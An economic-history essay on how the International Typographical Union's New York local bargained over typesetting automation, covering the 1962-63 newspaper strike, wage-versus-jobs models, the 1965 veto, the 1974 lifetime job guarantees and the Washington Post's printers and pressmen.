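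The union's jurisdiction also did not extend beyond the newspaper, because the people who punched agency tape did not work for the papers that used it. The printers responded by extending the logic of bogus. In New York they had the right to reset any type that came from outside, including stock-market tables. In 1962 the publishers demanded the freedom to set stock and financial tables from tape supplied by the Associated Press and United Press International. That dispute was not resolved until the settlement of the strike that followed.

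A right to reset was a much greater obstacle to tape than it had been to mats. To use tape, a publisher had to buy equipment to read it and pay for the tape service. If printers keyed the tables again anyway, the publisher saved no labor to cover that cost. This is the clearest case so far of a union rule that could have slowed a machine's adoption, at least for one kind of text. New York's publishers were still asking to use tape for their tables about ten years after the agencies began sending it.

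Union papers elsewhere adopted the Teletypesetter. MaCurdy and Pencavel's data cover newspapers in 13 American towns with ITU locals at various dates between 1945 and 1973. On average, a paper had 9.6 ordinary typesetting machines and 1.3 Teletypesetters, though papers in two of the towns had no Teletypesetters in any year covered. Without similar figures for non-union papers, it is hard to say whether the contracts slowed adoption. The gain from Teletypesetters in these towns was modest. MaCurdy and Pencavel estimate that 10 percent more printers was associated with about 7 percent more lines of advertising, while 10 percent more Teletypesetters was associated with less than 1 percent more.

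### Did the printers trade wages for jobs?

Staffing rules cost a publisher money that could have gone into wages, so a union that insists on them may be giving up pay for jobs. In the 1980s, economists tested this on the ITU, partly because its newspaper locals bargained separately and left good records. They compared two accounts of how unions and employers reach a deal.

A publisher employs L printers at a weekly wage w. Its profit is R(L) − wL, where R(L) is its revenue after all costs except the printers' pay. The union members' total gain from their jobs is (w − a)L, where a is what a printer could earn elsewhere. On the first account, the union and the publisher settle only the wage, and the publisher then hires printers until the last one adds exactly w to revenue. On the second, they settle the wage and the number of jobs together.

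Suppose a is $60 and R(L) = 160L − L², so the Lth printer adds about 160 − 2L dollars a week. The table shows what happens if the union chooses the wage that is best for its members, if the two sides agree on both wage and staffing, and if the publisher then breaks the staffing agreement.

| Arrangement | Weekly wage | Printers | Members' gain | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union sets the wage, publisher sets staffing | $110 | 25 | $1,250 | $625 |
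| Both sides agree on wage and staffing | $90 | 50 | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Publisher keeps the $90 wage but cuts staff | $90 | 35 | $1,050 | $1,225 |

The agreement on both wage and staffing is better for both sides than the first arrangement. But the fiftieth printer costs $90 a week and adds only $60, so the publisher would like to cut staff as soon as the wage is settled. The union needs a rule to prevent this, and the rule will look like featherbedding to an outsider. Bogus fits the example imperfectly, because the extra printers in the example do work worth $60 a week, while reset advertisements were worth nothing. But bogus served the same purpose by setting a minimum on staffing.

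Dertouzos and Pencavel (1980), in *Wage and Employment Determination under Trade Unionism*, assumed the first account and used wages and employment in several cities from 1946 to 1965 to infer the aims behind the ITU's wage policy. A more flexible formula fitted the data better than either of two simple aims, the largest total wage bill and the largest total gain over what members could earn in other jobs. At the Cincinnati Post, which they studied most closely, the union put a large weight on jobs relative to wages, although the balance varied a good deal between cities. Farber (1984), in *The Analysis of Union Behavior*, a survey of this research, raised the serious objection that the method assumes the union could impose any wage it liked. If publishers held wages down by resisting, the union would look more concerned about jobs than it was.

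MaCurdy and Pencavel tested the first account. A publisher free to choose staffing will divide spending between printers and machines so that the last dollar spent on each adds the same output. If the union makes the publisher keep extra printers, the last dollar spent on printers will add less than the last dollar spent on machines. Using 279 yearly observations from the 13 towns, MaCurdy and Pencavel estimated how much printers and machines each added to the advertising a paper carried, and compared the results with wages and the cost of equipment. Every version of the test rejected free choice of staffing. The results were broadly consistent with bargaining over both wages and jobs, though they could not prove it. These small papers rarely set bogus, so it can hardly explain the extra jobs, and the study does not identify which rules or customs did. It left out papers once they began photographic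 typesetting, so it cannot show whether such rules delayed the switch to cold type.

MaCurdy and Pencavel also estimate that the typical local would have wanted a raise of between one and six cents an hour, in 1967 dollars, to accept the loss of one job. They read this as a sign that the union cared more about wages than jobs. That seems too strong. The locals averaged 36 or 37 printers, so a raise of that size for everyone totals between about 40 cents and $2 an hour. Printers earned about 60 cents an hour more than factory workers in durable goods. On most of the estimates, then, the members together were willing to give up at least as much to save a job as it was worth to the person who held it.

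Brown and Ashenfelter (1986), in *Testing the Efficiency of Employment Contracts*, used a simpler test, also on ITU contracts. In the example above, the best number of printers for the two sides together is 50, whatever wage they agree on, because the fiftieth printer adds just the $60 that he or she could earn elsewhere. Employment should then depend on wages in other jobs and not on the union wage. If the publisher chooses staffing alone, it should depend on the union wage and not on wages elsewhere. They therefore estimated an equation of the form

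log L = c + b₁ log w + b₂ log a + other factors

and looked at whether b₁ or b₂ was zero.

Later economists have interpreted Brown and Ashenfelter's results differently. Farber, using a 1983 draft, reported that the union wage clearly affected employment even after allowing for wages elsewhere, which suggests that the contracts were not fully efficient. Lawson (2008), in *Is Collective Bargaining Pareto Efficient?*, treated the published paper as at least some evidence for joint bargaining over wages and jobs. The two readings are compatible if wages elsewhere also mattered, because the union would then have influenced staffing without controlling it. The test also depends on an assumed formula for what the union wants, and Lawson notes that the first estimates were so poor that Brown and Ashenfelter used a simpler approximation instead.

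Farber concluded that the ITU had "at best, partial control over employment", which fits the way the contracts worked. The printers gave up some pay for jobs, at least in the small towns and in the deals over bogus, but they could not fix the number of jobs directly. Farber thought few unions could, because an employer knows more than the union about how much business there is and can blame any cut on a fall in demand. Bogus partly got around this problem, because the printers could judge whether staffing could fall by counting the work on the hook, without seeing the publisher's accounts.

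## The New York newspaper strike of 1962-63

By 1962 New York's publishers wanted to print stock-market tables from news-agency tape without paying their own printers to reset them. They pressed Big Six, the ITU's New York local, to accept this in a new contract, since the old one ran out that December. Big Six had its own demands. At 2 a.m. on December 8 its members walked out of the World-Telegram & Sun, the Journal-American, the Daily News and the New York Times. The city's other three main dailies, the Herald Tribune, the Mirror and the Post, belonged to the same publishers' association, and they closed and locked out their workers within hours. The strike lasted 114 days. It idled some 17,000 of the industry's 19,704 employees, according to the Daily News, though only about 3,000 of those out of work were printers.

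### What each side wanted

The union opened the talks in July 1962 with 48 proposed changes to the contract. The publishers estimated that these would cost $98 a week for each printer, a figure that Vanity Fair later reported as a pay demand. By the strike deadline the union had come down to $38 and the publishers had gone up from $8.50 to $9.20. Time's *Labor* (1963), a cover story from the strike's twelfth week, listed the union's remaining demands, mainly a raise of $19 on a weekly wage of $145 and a 35-hour week in place of 36¼ hours. The others were for vacation, sick leave and night pay.

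Time put the cost of the publishers' offer of $9.20 a week at $9 million a year. For 3,000 printers alone it would have been about $1.4 million, so the publishers were evidently assuming that every other union would get the same.

That assumption was also behind the union's demand for a new expiry date. The Newspaper Guild, which represented reporters and office staff, had contracts ending on October 31, while those of the nine other unions ended on December 7. The Guild therefore settled first, and the publishers offered its terms to everyone else. In November 1962 the Guild settled with the Daily News for about $8 after an eight-day strike, and Bertram Powers, the president of Big Six, warned the publishers not to impose that settlement on the craft unions. He wanted the printers' contract to end on the same date as the Guild's. October 31 was also a better date to threaten a strike, because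 it came just before elections and the Christmas advertising season, when publishers earned a quarter of their yearly income.

Powers wanted his members to run any automated typesetting machines the papers installed, much as the ITU had claimed the Linotype keyboard in 1889. He refused to bargain over bogus, which cost the publishers more than a million dollars a year. According to *The Newspaper Strike*, a January 1963 editorial in The Harvard Crimson, the publishers had offered to fire nobody to make room for new machines and only to leave vacancies unfilled when printers died or retired. The union turned this down. The editorial's explanation was that printers regarded their jobs as property they could pass on to their children.

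Accounts differ on how much automation mattered. The Crimson called it the central issue, and Vanity Fair agrees, but Powers told Time in February that the expiry date was "the most important issue of all right now". Pay alone probably would not have caused a strike this long, because leaders of the pressmen and the drivers were close to accepting the publishers' offer when the printers walked out. The printers had more to lose from tape than the other two unions, and they thought that they, as the oldest and strongest union, should set the pattern instead of the Guild.

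Much of the evidence from the time comes from the publishers' side. *Labor's Monkey Wrench*, a study of newsweekly coverage of the strike, found that Time, Newsweek and U.S. News & World Report favored the publishers and misrepresented the union's case. The Daily News, which was itself struck by the union, agrees with Time on the offers and demands, but Time's view that Powers was mainly to blame deserves less trust.

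### How the strike lasted 114 days

Powers expected a long strike and prepared for one. According to a passage in *Union printers and controlled automation* (Kelber and Schlesinger, 1967), written by two members of Big Six and quoted in Vanity Fair, he had studied the photoengravers' strike of 1953, which lasted 11 days, and the delivery drivers' stoppage of 1958, which lasted 17. He thought both had failed because the unions could not hold out. He built up the local's strike fund and formed a joint committee of the newspaper unions. On December 2 his members voted 2,003 to 47 to strike.

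By February the ITU's national strike fund was running low, partly because of a newspaper strike in Cleveland. The union asked its members to pay 3 percent of their gross earnings into it. They had rejected a similar levy a few months earlier, and the publishers were counting on another refusal. This time members in 752 locals approved it by 62,913 to 21,869. If 100,000 members paid 3 percent of a wage of about $120, the levy brought in some $360,000 a week, or $120 for each striking printer in New York. The amount available to each was probably lower, since other strikes drew on the same fund, but with this income the publishers could no longer expect the printers to run out of money.

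The publishers did not try to print without the striking printers. Chicago's newspapers had done so in 1947 by using typewriters, and Time criticized New York's publishers for not following Portland, Oregon, where two dailies had kept publishing through a walkout that had lasted three years. But typewriters replaced only the compositors. Members of ten unions produced and distributed New York's papers, and a publisher also needed pressmen and drivers who would cross a picket line. In a 1965 strike, nine unions refused to cross the Newspaper Guild's picket line.

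The publishers were the first to split. The Daily News (1963) reported that Dorothy Schiff, the owner of the Post, left the publishers' association on February 28 after making a private agreement with Powers. Her paper was back on sale on March 4, after 86 days. Marian Heiskell, then married to the publisher of the Times, later called this a betrayal that had prolonged the strike. Schiff's departure probably did not prolong it, because the other publishers settled with Powers on March 8, four days after the Post began to have the city's readers and advertisers to itself.

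The strike lasted another three weeks because union members would not ratify the terms their leaders had negotiated. The printers voted the settlement down 1,621 to 1,557, as Time reported, and approved it a week later. The photoengravers, who had joined the strike, rejected their own terms and held out until March 31.

A. H. Raskin, the Times's labor reporter, published a long account of the dispute the next day. It begins "This is a history of failure", a line quoted in WNYC's *People Without Papers*. Raskin blamed personalities as well as machinery, and one government mediator described Powers to him as "honest, clean, democratic—and impossible".

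### What the printers won

Theodore Kheel, a labor lawyer who advised Mayor Robert Wagner, devised the terms. The package was worth $12.63 a week. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1963) recorded raises of $4 a week in each of the two years, with the rest going to shorter hours, a bigger pension contribution, night pay and sick leave. Some accounts instead treat the whole package as a pay rise.

| Issue | What Big Six wanted | What it got |
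|---|---|---|
| Weekly raise | $19 | $4 in each of two years |
| Whole package, per week | $38, against an offer of $9.20 | $12.63 |
| Working week | 35 hours | 35 hours |
| Paid sick leave | 5 days a year | 3 days, up from 1 |
| Contract expiry | The Guild's date, October 31 | One date for all the unions |
| News-agency tape | The right to set the text again | A share of the savings |

The strikers lost more in wages than they gained from the settlement. A printer earning $145 a week lost about $2,360 over 114 days, before counting strike benefits. The settlement was worth $3.43 a week more than the publishers' last offer, or at most $357 over the life of the contract. At that rate, a printer would need about 13 years to recover the loss.

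The printers did better on their standing among the unions, because the Guild would no longer settle first. But the common expiration date for the contracts was not the one Powers had wanted. The Guild's next contract at the Times ran out on March 31, 1965, well away from Christmas and the elections.

The publishers won the right to install tape-driven Teletypesetters and promised the unions a share of the savings. This made faster automation possible, at least in theory, because the old right to reset had left no savings to share. Harry Bridges's West Coast longshoremen had made a broader bargain in 1960, when they let shipping companies automate in return for fixed payments into a fund for displaced workers. The New York agreement left the size of the printers' share to be settled later.

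### The veto of 1965 and the Post's computer

In the next contract, in the spring of 1965, the publishers agreed to let the union veto the installation of any new automation equipment. This gave the printers more control over the pace of automation than any other American local described so far had. By September the publishers already regretted it, according to Time's *Newspapers*. The Times had also promised its printers that it would reduce their numbers only by attrition, which was much the same offer the union had refused before the strike.

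The veto alarmed the Guild, which feared that jobs on the new machines would go to printers. It demanded a veto of its own and struck the Times that September, and most of the other papers shut down too. Kheel, mediating again, called the printers' veto "a confession of failure" by the publishers. After three weeks the Guild settled for a promise that it would not lose jurisdiction over jobs connected with new machines. If each union had been given a veto, the publishers would have needed the consent of all of them to use a new machine.

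The Post's attempt to install a computer shows how Big Six used its position. Newspapers were starting to buy computers that decided where each line should end and how to space it, which Linotype operators had always done at the keyboard. In 1965 Schiff spent weeks trying to install one, but the union asked for half of the savings on wages. She called this an "enormous tribute" that she could not pay while the paper was in financial trouble, and gave up the computer, according to Time's *Unions*.

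Some machines would still be worth buying if the union took half the savings. Suppose a computer would save $200,000 a year in wages and cost $120,000 a year to own and run. The publisher would gain $80,000 a year if it kept all the savings, but lose $20,000 a year if it gave half to the union. If the computer cost only $60,000 a year, the publisher would gain $40,000 even after giving up half. In general, the savings have to be at least twice the cost, so the union's demand discourages publishers from buying expensive machines but has less effect as prices fall.

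Big Six might have done better to accept a smaller share of the savings from the Post than to get nothing. Powers may have worried that a low settlement there would set the terms at the Times and the Daily News, where the savings would be much larger. He could also wait, because Big Six had contracts with about 600 commercial printing shops, which could hire printers if a newspaper closed. The Guild's reporters had no such alternative, and its officers were nearly as alarmed as the publishers by the printers' resistance to computers.

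The Los Angeles Times, which kept unions out, was among the papers that rushed to install computers such as the RCA 301 in the early 1960s. The contrast with the Post suggests that Big Six slowed automation in New York, and so does the timing, since the New York Times did not finish replacing hot metal until July 1978. It is harder to say how much of that delay the union caused. Most of New York's papers were losing money in 1965 and might have put off buying computers even if the printers had asked for nothing. The Post is better evidence of the union's effect, because its publisher wanted a computer and gave it up because of what the union demanded in return.

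### Did the strike kill four newspapers?

Four of the city's seven dailies were gone by May 1967. The Mirror closed in October 1963. The Herald Tribune, the World-Telegram and the Journal-American merged in 1966, but a new strike delayed the combined paper's launch by more than four months. AP's *Pressmen Ratify Pact at New York's Struck World Journal Tribune* (1966) called the strike the longest newspaper strike in the city's history. The combined paper lasted less than a year. Tom Wolfe, a former Herald Tribune reporter, told Vanity Fair that stubborn union leaders had killed all four papers.

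The strike cost the nine affected papers, including two on Long Island, more than $100 million in sales and advertising, although about half of that would have gone to wages and benefits. The Times and the Herald Tribune then doubled their price to ten cents, and many commuters who used to buy two papers now bought one, according to 6sqft's *How two 1960s strikes shaped NYC's newspaper culture forever*. Weekday sales of six of the dailies were still down almost 12 percent that September.

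But New York had 19 dailies in the 1920s, so the city had already lost twelve when Powers called the strike. The Mirror was already losing money. Scott Sherman, who wrote the Vanity Fair article, said in WNYC Studios' *Great Newspaper Strike 1962 1963* that only the Times had been economically strong. Powers, however, struck the Journal-American and the World-Telegram because he thought they were sound enough to survive a strike. Both were afternoon papers, and their readers were moving away. Between the 1950 and 1960 censuses, the city's population fell slightly, while that of Nassau County, just outside it on Long Island, nearly doubled. Trucks had to carry afternoon papers to the suburbs through daytime traffic, and people there could watch the evening news instead.

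The strike helped television, so the two were not wholly separate causes. Within days, the trade magazine Broadcasting (1962) reported that stations were lengthening their news programs and hiring newspaper staff. WCBS added $50,000 a week to its news budget, and WNBC doubled the length of its newscast. Some readers who switched to television never returned to newspapers.

The Herald Tribune was the most likely casualty of the strike. It returned with 92,000 fewer daily readers and an annual payroll that was $1.26 million higher. If costs rose in line with the settlement package, the publishers' own offer of $9.20 would have added about $920,000 of that increase, leaving about $340,000 due to the strike. The lost readers did more damage, because advertisers paid for circulation and the Times was well placed to take both readers and advertisers.

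The Post, though small and short of money, outlived all four. It helped that Schiff had resumed publishing early and was outside the association, so her paper could also publish during the Guild's strike in 1965. After the merged paper failed, the Post was the city's only major afternoon daily, which suggests that there had been too few afternoon readers and too little advertising to support three. The strike probably brought most of these closures forward by a few years, and the Herald Tribune's perhaps by more.

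## Automation in return for jobs for life: New York and Washington, 1974-1978

In July 1974, Big Six gave up the veto over new typesetting equipment that it had held for nine years, and the New York Times and the Daily News gained the right to automate their composing rooms as they pleased. In return, the papers promised 1,785 people a job for as long as they wanted one. The union agreed very late, after the News had already shown that it could publish without its printers, but it still won terms that almost every voting member accepted.

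### How the Daily News managed without its printers

Long before the veto, Big Six had a reliable way of keeping machines out. *Adapt or Resist* (Parker, 2022), which compares how American unions responded to automation, describes how the local first blocked a new machine until the publishers agreed that only its members would run it, then demanded rules that made the machine too expensive to be worth using. Before 1955 no New York daily had a Teletypesetter working in its composing room, although about 3,000 were running elsewhere in the country. A 1961 agreement let the papers use them, but each paper had to train twice as many operators as it needed, on full pay, in a 70-week course that cost $2,000 a student. By 1962 only papers that also printed editions outside the city had found the machines worth the money. So a strong local could hold back the Teletypesetter for years, which the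 figures from small towns could not show.

The local could also pressure the papers at less cost than a strike. Printers would stop work to hold a chapel meeting in the composing room, and nobody set type until it ended. By late April 1967, meetings were taking up 15 hours of each working day at the Daily News, and in May 1970 they took up 17 hours a day at the Times. The papers renewed the veto both times. The Long Island Star-Journal warned in 1967 that it would go out of business unless it could cut costs by automating. Big Six refused and struck the paper the following March, and the paper closed permanently.

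The 1970 contracts expired in 1973, and the publishers wanted to end the veto. According to Vanity Fair, Powers disguised himself as a Daily News apprentice that September and slipped into a printing trade show. He asked a salesman whether the latest photocomposing machine was worthwhile, and the salesman replied that it was good enough to make unionized printers irrelevant.

When the chapel meetings began again that fall, the Times won a court order against them, and the News won one in the winter. Big Six got the orders lifted in the spring of 1974 and resumed its meetings at the News. By then the News had phototypesetting machines running, with operators from outside the ITU, and after 19 days of meetings it started using the machines to set the paper. In the confrontation that followed, Powers destroyed a magnesium plate made with the new process. Police arrested him for trespassing,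 and the printers walked out.

Parker calls the stoppage a 16-day wildcat strike. Freeman's *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, a chapter on New York's unions and the loss of blue-collar work, describes it as an 18-day lockout, as does the caption to *New York Daily News Printers Locked Out*, Tamiment Library's photographs from May 7. Either way, the News could print two million copies a day without its printers.

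Even with the machines, the News needed pressmen and drivers to cross the picket line, and this time they did. Helen Zalph, the Daily News printer, recalled in her History Matters interview that some members of the other unions did the printers' work, and that "it looked very dangerous whether we would get back at all".

The alliance that Powers had built in 1962 had broken up, and Freeman's account suggests one reason. During the 114-day strike, members of the other newspaper unions resented getting smaller strike benefits than the printers, or none. Parker's theory suggests another. A single-craft union bears nearly all the losses from a machine that replaces its craft, so the other crafts have little reason to give up wages for its fight.

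### The terms of the 1974 contract

The contract ran for eleven years, a length Freeman calls unprecedented. The publishers could install any equipment they liked, ignore seniority when they assigned or retrained printers, drop the old work rules and shrink the composing room by attrition. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* counts 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes with guaranteed jobs, 810 of them at the Times. The guarantee would stand even if the two sides never signed another contract. The New York Post, which bargained separately, reached a nearly identical agreement a month later.

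Printers also got better pensions, a retirement bonus and a six-month paid "productivity leave". The publishers refused to shorten the working week because they feared the other unions would ask for the same. The leave spread the work a little without setting that precedent. If every printer took six months off once in eleven years, about one in 22 would be away at any time. Freeman puts the retirement bonus at $2,500, while Parker gives early-retirement bonuses of up to $15,000. They may be describing different parts of the same scheme.

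The members voted in late July by dropping white or black marbles. The white marbles won by 1,009 to 41, according to TIME's *New York Goes Modern*.

Parker went through the local's ballots from 1948 on and found that members voted overwhelmingly for contracts that kept machines out, as in 1970, when the vote was 293 to 8. When a contract let some machines in, they voted it down first and then narrowly passed it, sometimes after changes. The 1974 contract allowed all machines, yet it won 96 percent of the vote. Parker concludes that the members had been defending their own jobs all along and not the union as an organization, since a union that accepts no replacements for its members will eventually have no members.

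This is persuasive about what the members wanted, but the guarantee alone can't explain the vote. The publishers had already offered protection against layoffs in 1962 and 1965, and the union had wanted more. The 1974 promise was firmer because it would outlast the contract. But the members had also just watched the Daily News publish without them, which made refusing much riskier. Both changes came within a few months, so it's impossible to tell from a single vote how much each one mattered.

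It is less obvious why publishers promised anything to people they could do without. The News had managed without its printers for only two or three weeks, and the help it got from other unions might not have lasted. The Times was in a weaker position. It still had 160 Linotypes and took four more years to replace them, so a printers' strike could probably have shut it down. Both papers signed the same contract, so the printers at the News probably benefited from the stronger bargaining position of those at the Times. The guarantee also cost the publishers less than it sounds.

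### What the guarantee cost

The Times last used Linotypes to set an edition on July 2, 1978, almost exactly four years after the vote. The documentary *Farewell, Etaoin Shrdlu* recorded that night's work.

The following figures are an illustration and not the paper's accounts. They start from the 810 people guaranteed at the Times and assume that 7.5 percent of those remaining leave each year. That was roughly the rate at the Washington Post, where about 800 guaranteed printers in 1974 had become about 500 by October 1980, with the help of buyouts. The illustration also assumes that a cold-type composing room needs 300 people, which is a guess. If q is the share who leave each year, the number left after t years is

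810 × (1 − q)^t

| Years after signing | Guaranteed printers left | Yearly wages saved, in printers | Printers kept on but not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 0 | 510 |
| 5 | 549 | 261 | 249 |
| 10 | 371 | 439 | 71 |
| 20 | 170 | 510 | 0 |

If the machines had been ready in 1974 and there had been no guarantee, the Times could have dismissed 510 people at once and saved their wages every year. With the guarantee, it would have saved wages only as people left. The surplus of workers would have disappeared during the thirteenth year, by which time the paper would have paid for about 2,980 years of work it did not need, or 29 percent of the 10,200 years of wages it could have saved over 20 years without the guarantee.

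The Times relied on its Linotypes until 1978, and on these assumptions more than 200 of the 810 printers would have left by then. Counting only from the conversion, the Times would have paid about 1,290 years of wages for unneeded work, or 16 percent of the possible saving up to 1994. If a printer cost $20,000 a year, the guarantee cost about $26 million over nine years. After the losses of 1962-63, a publisher had good reason to prefer that to another long stoppage.

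The length and cost of the surplus depend heavily on how fast people leave. If 4 percent left each year, the surplus would last into the twenty-fifth year and cost about 3,600 years of wages, nearly three times as much.

The few known figures fit the higher rate of 7.5 percent a year better than the lower one. Bolshevik Tendency's *The Decline of the Printers Union* (2020), which seems to reproduce a much older article by a far-left group hostile to the union's leaders, gives a figure of barely 300 union printers at the Times some time after 1986. The illustration gives 294 for 1987. The illustration is less accurate for later years because a steady rate ignores age. Vanity Fair describes most of the men who walked out of the Times in 1962 as being in their 40s. They were between about 52 and 61 when they won their guarantee, so many of them had only ten years or so left to work. At 7.5 percent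 a year, about 40 of the 810 would still have been at the paper in 2012, but Vanity Fair found one.

The illustration leaves out the price of the machines and the wages of people who took over the printers' tasks. Chang (1993), in *The Buyout Boom* (American Journalism Review), reports that newspapers added newsroom staff in the 1980s partly to do work that production workers used to do. The added newsroom wages therefore offset some of the savings in the composing room.

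The guarantee also gave publishers less reason to automate quickly, because a publisher who could not dismiss anyone gained little by installing every machine in the first year and did better by adding them about as quickly as printers left. This may be part of why the Times took four years to convert and the Washington Post, under a similar contract, took six. Ending the union's veto must have mattered more, though, since the Times could not have converted without the union's permission before then.

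Parker credits Big Six with holding off automation for more than a decade. That seems right for the Teletypesetter and for line-spacing computers like the one Dorothy Schiff gave up, but less certain for the complete change to cold type. Many American papers switched in the 1960s, but the Washington Post finished two years after the Times, and APWU's history says that other large newspapers converted on schedules similar to the Post's. Many of those papers also had ITU contracts, so the comparison does not rule out that the union caused delay. It does suggest that a paper's size mattered too, and that New York papers would not have given up hot metal by 1965 even without Big Six.

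### Paying people to leave, or making them want to

Once a newspaper had machines that could do the work, it saved money whenever a printer with a job guarantee left early. In the illustration, a printer who took a buyout in 1978 would have saved the Times up to nine years of wages, and even the largest bonus Parker mentions was less than one year's wages at the assumed $20,000. The offer appealed mainly to printers who were close to retirement or had other work waiting. Chang dates the newspaper industry's preference for buyouts to the 1970s, when publishers used them to persuade production workers to give up lifetime guarantees.

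The practice lasted as long as the guarantees did. A later contract in Detroit offered about 90 printers with guaranteed jobs $70,000 each to retire early, according to the Communications Workers of America (CWA), the union that absorbed the ITU.

The Chicago Sun-Times was harsher. Its contract protected 96 printers until 2004 and entitled them to a journeyman's wage until they resigned, retired, died or gave the paper cause to dismiss them. From January 1997 the contract also let the paper move them to other jobs against their will, as long as it kept paying the printer's rate. The paper then announced that it would transfer 15 printers to door-to-door sales, which it normally left to outside contractors. Anyone who preferred to leave could take $53,104 and a contribution to health insurance. The paper soon extended the plan to ten more people.

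At least 15 printers, aged 50 to 74, went into sales and another 15 took the money, together nearly a third of the protected group. Only five printers moved to platemaking and engraving, where their skills would have been useful, and the paper filled the remaining skilled jobs with younger people, most of them in their twenties. The printers' local complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. Its district director found reasonable cause to believe that the paper had discriminated by age, and inferred that it had chosen sales work because the printers would want to quit. These details come from CWA's *Chicago Sun-Times Printers Win Age Bias Ruling*, so they are one party's account, although it quotes the director's finding at length.

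The Sun-Times had no other obvious reason to pay a craftsman's wage for work it could buy from a contractor. Its printers had secured their jobs and pay but not the kind of work they would do, and a long guarantee gives an employer years to exploit that gap. The New York contract left a similar gap by letting the publishers ignore seniority when assigning work, but there is no sign that the Times or the News used it to drive people out.

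### Inside the new composing room

*Cold Type* (Hochwald 1988), an anthropologist's dissertation on New York's newspaper workers, begins in the Times's composing room in July 1978, the month of the conversion. The printers had taken an eight-week course on the new equipment and remarked scornfully that their teachers were typists. Those still working on Linotypes competed to show Hochwald how fast and accurately they could set type. Discarded machines were piling up behind a partition to be sold as scrap, and the printers made uneasy jokes comparing themselves to the machines.

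The new room was cleaner, cooler and quieter, and some printers were glad to wear ordinary clothes to work. One told Hochwald that in the old days nobody had cared how hot it was, and that the air conditioning was "not for us, it's for the machines". The paper had hired no printers since 1974, and there were already too many for the work. Men who used to discuss union business and the news now squabbled over small things. They still pasted up the pages by hand, but expected a computer to do that next. The guarantee had removed the fear of dismissal, but it did not give them enough to do or restore the value of a skill that had taken six years to learn.

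The change also weakened the chapel. Zalph said that one person could once see the whole composing room at the News from one end, but the printers now sat in separate areas according to the machine they used. Jurisdiction became almost impossible to enforce. The contract allowed reporters to send stories to the computer from their own terminals but not to proofread or correct them, and a printer could not tell whether a reporter had called up a story and changed a word.

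In 1889 the ITU could claim the Linotype keyboard because somebody had to key every story a second time and a printer was the best person to do it. Once a reporter's own typing produced the type, nobody had to key the story again, so the union lost its basis for that claim.

### The people the guarantee left out

The guarantee covered only people already at work in July 1974, and only they voted on the agreement. After that, new newspaper printers in New York could not expect a job at the Times or the News, and a union member who arrived with a traveling card had presumably lost the chance of regular work there.

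Freeman calls the security that printers and longshoremen of that generation enjoyed "a magnificent accomplishment of trade unionism", but he says that New York's unions generally could not protect jobs for the next generation. Bolshevik Tendency is harsher, arguing that the attrition clauses guaranteed only a shrinking union.

The criticism holds only if some alternative would have kept jobs open for newcomers, and by May 1974 it is hard to find one. The Daily News could already print without its existing workers. If the union had held out, it might have lost the guarantee and still had no places to offer the young. The veto had not kept the composing room at its old size either. By Bolshevik Tendency's count, the Times had 1,200 union printers in 1960, and by 1974 it guaranteed jobs to 810. The two figures may not cover quite the same people, but about a third of the jobs had probably gone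 before the contract that critics blame.

Barnett criticized the bottle blowers for continuing to train apprentices for a disappearing craft, and his criticism suggests a different defense of the New York contract. The contract let in no newcomers, so no young printer spent six years learning to set type for the Times and then lost the job to a computer. The people left out lost an opportunity, which is a smaller harm than losing a livelihood in middle age, but they had no say.

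A better criticism is that in the 1960s, when Big Six could still stop every paper in the city, it might have asked for more than the security of its own members. It could have sought training places in the computer work that was replacing typesetting, for example. The national union did open a school in Colorado Springs to teach its members the new processes. But by the time the contracts came, Big Six was bargaining over how its members would leave the trade.

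### The Washington Post's printers and its pressmen

In 1974 the Washington Post had about 1,000 printers sharing some 700 regular jobs, and it had already converted parts of the paper to cold type. The printers had struck the year before, and management had quickly met their demands. Their new six-year contract let the Post phase in computerized production and guaranteed them jobs for life. About a fifth took a buyout straight away. The Post offered further buyouts every two or three years, and the last printers accepted severance soon after their contract expired in late 2000.

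The Post's pressmen, who belonged to a different union, went on strike on October 1, 1975. At about four that morning, a group of them disabled the presses. The Post later put the damage at $269,000, while another estimate was $12,900. The Post did not publish the next day but then resumed.

Management had been preparing for more than two years, sending executives to a training center in Oklahoma to learn to run presses. It used a helicopter to get into the building past the pickets. Several other unions refused to cross the picket line, but more than 500 journalists refused to support the strike. The Post estimated that it lost $3 million in revenue in the first two weeks. By December much of the revenue had returned, and the paper began to hire replacements. The last of the unions that had supported the pressmen went back to work in February 1976. The Post expected to save $2 million that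 year by employing non-union pressmen. In 1977 a court sentenced 14 of the strikers for the damage, to penalties ranging from fines to a year in jail.

The Post gave its printers jobs for life but replaced its pressmen within about 18 months. The main reason was probably that executives could learn to run a press well enough to get a paper out, and had already done so when the pressmen's strike began. The Post had no comparable preparation for losing 1,000 printers in 1974, and it kept using Linotypes for another six years.

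The two crafts also differed in what they could offer the Post. The printers could agree to let their work disappear, which would save the Post money every year once they had gone, so it could afford to keep them until then. The pressmen could not offer this, because a newspaper that prints its own copies will always need people to run the presses. Guaranteeing them jobs for life would not have led to similar savings, while replacing them saved money at once.

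The journalists' refusal mattered because the Post still needed stories to print. Their union, the Newspaper Guild, had struck the paper in 1974 without support from the other unions, which must have left them reluctant to help. The damage to the presses probably hardened their attitude. It also did little for the pressmen, since it stopped the paper for one day and gave the Post a strong argument against taking them back.

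In New York, too, members of other unions had crossed the picket line in 1974, but the printers still won their guarantee. A union could survive the loss of its allies if the publisher still needed its members, as the Times did. The Washington pressmen had lost their allies, and their publisher no longer needed them.

### The end of the ITU

By APWU's figures, the ITU's membership peaked at about 120,000 in the late 1960s and had fallen to about 45,000 by 1986, when it merged into the Communications Workers. The newspaper guarantees account for only part of this. They kept existing members in work while stopping recruitment at the papers that signed them, but printers also worked in thousands of commercial shops. *As the Ink Fades* (Neuschatz, 2017), a Jacobin interview about the typesetting industry, describes how work left the type shops entirely and moved to office workers' desks. Desktop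 publishing therefore also removed the commercial jobs that had helped Powers wait out the newspapers in 1965.

Zagorsky (2023), a business-school lecturer, worked for a small company that sold systems to automate the layout of display advertisements, which newspapers still needed printers to do after computerizing their news pages. Large newspapers paid millions of dollars for these systems, but cheap desktop computers soon put the company out of business.

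Zagorsky thinks the typesetters were partly responsible for automation, because their high pay and their ability to stop production made publishers eager to buy computers. This is partly right, since publishers voted money for research into new printing processes during the Chicago strike of 1947-49. But if militancy had been the main cause, New York should have automated early. Instead, the Los Angeles Times, which had no union, rushed to buy computers. The new systems were worth having even where printers were docile and badly paid, because they saved the labor of typing every story twice.

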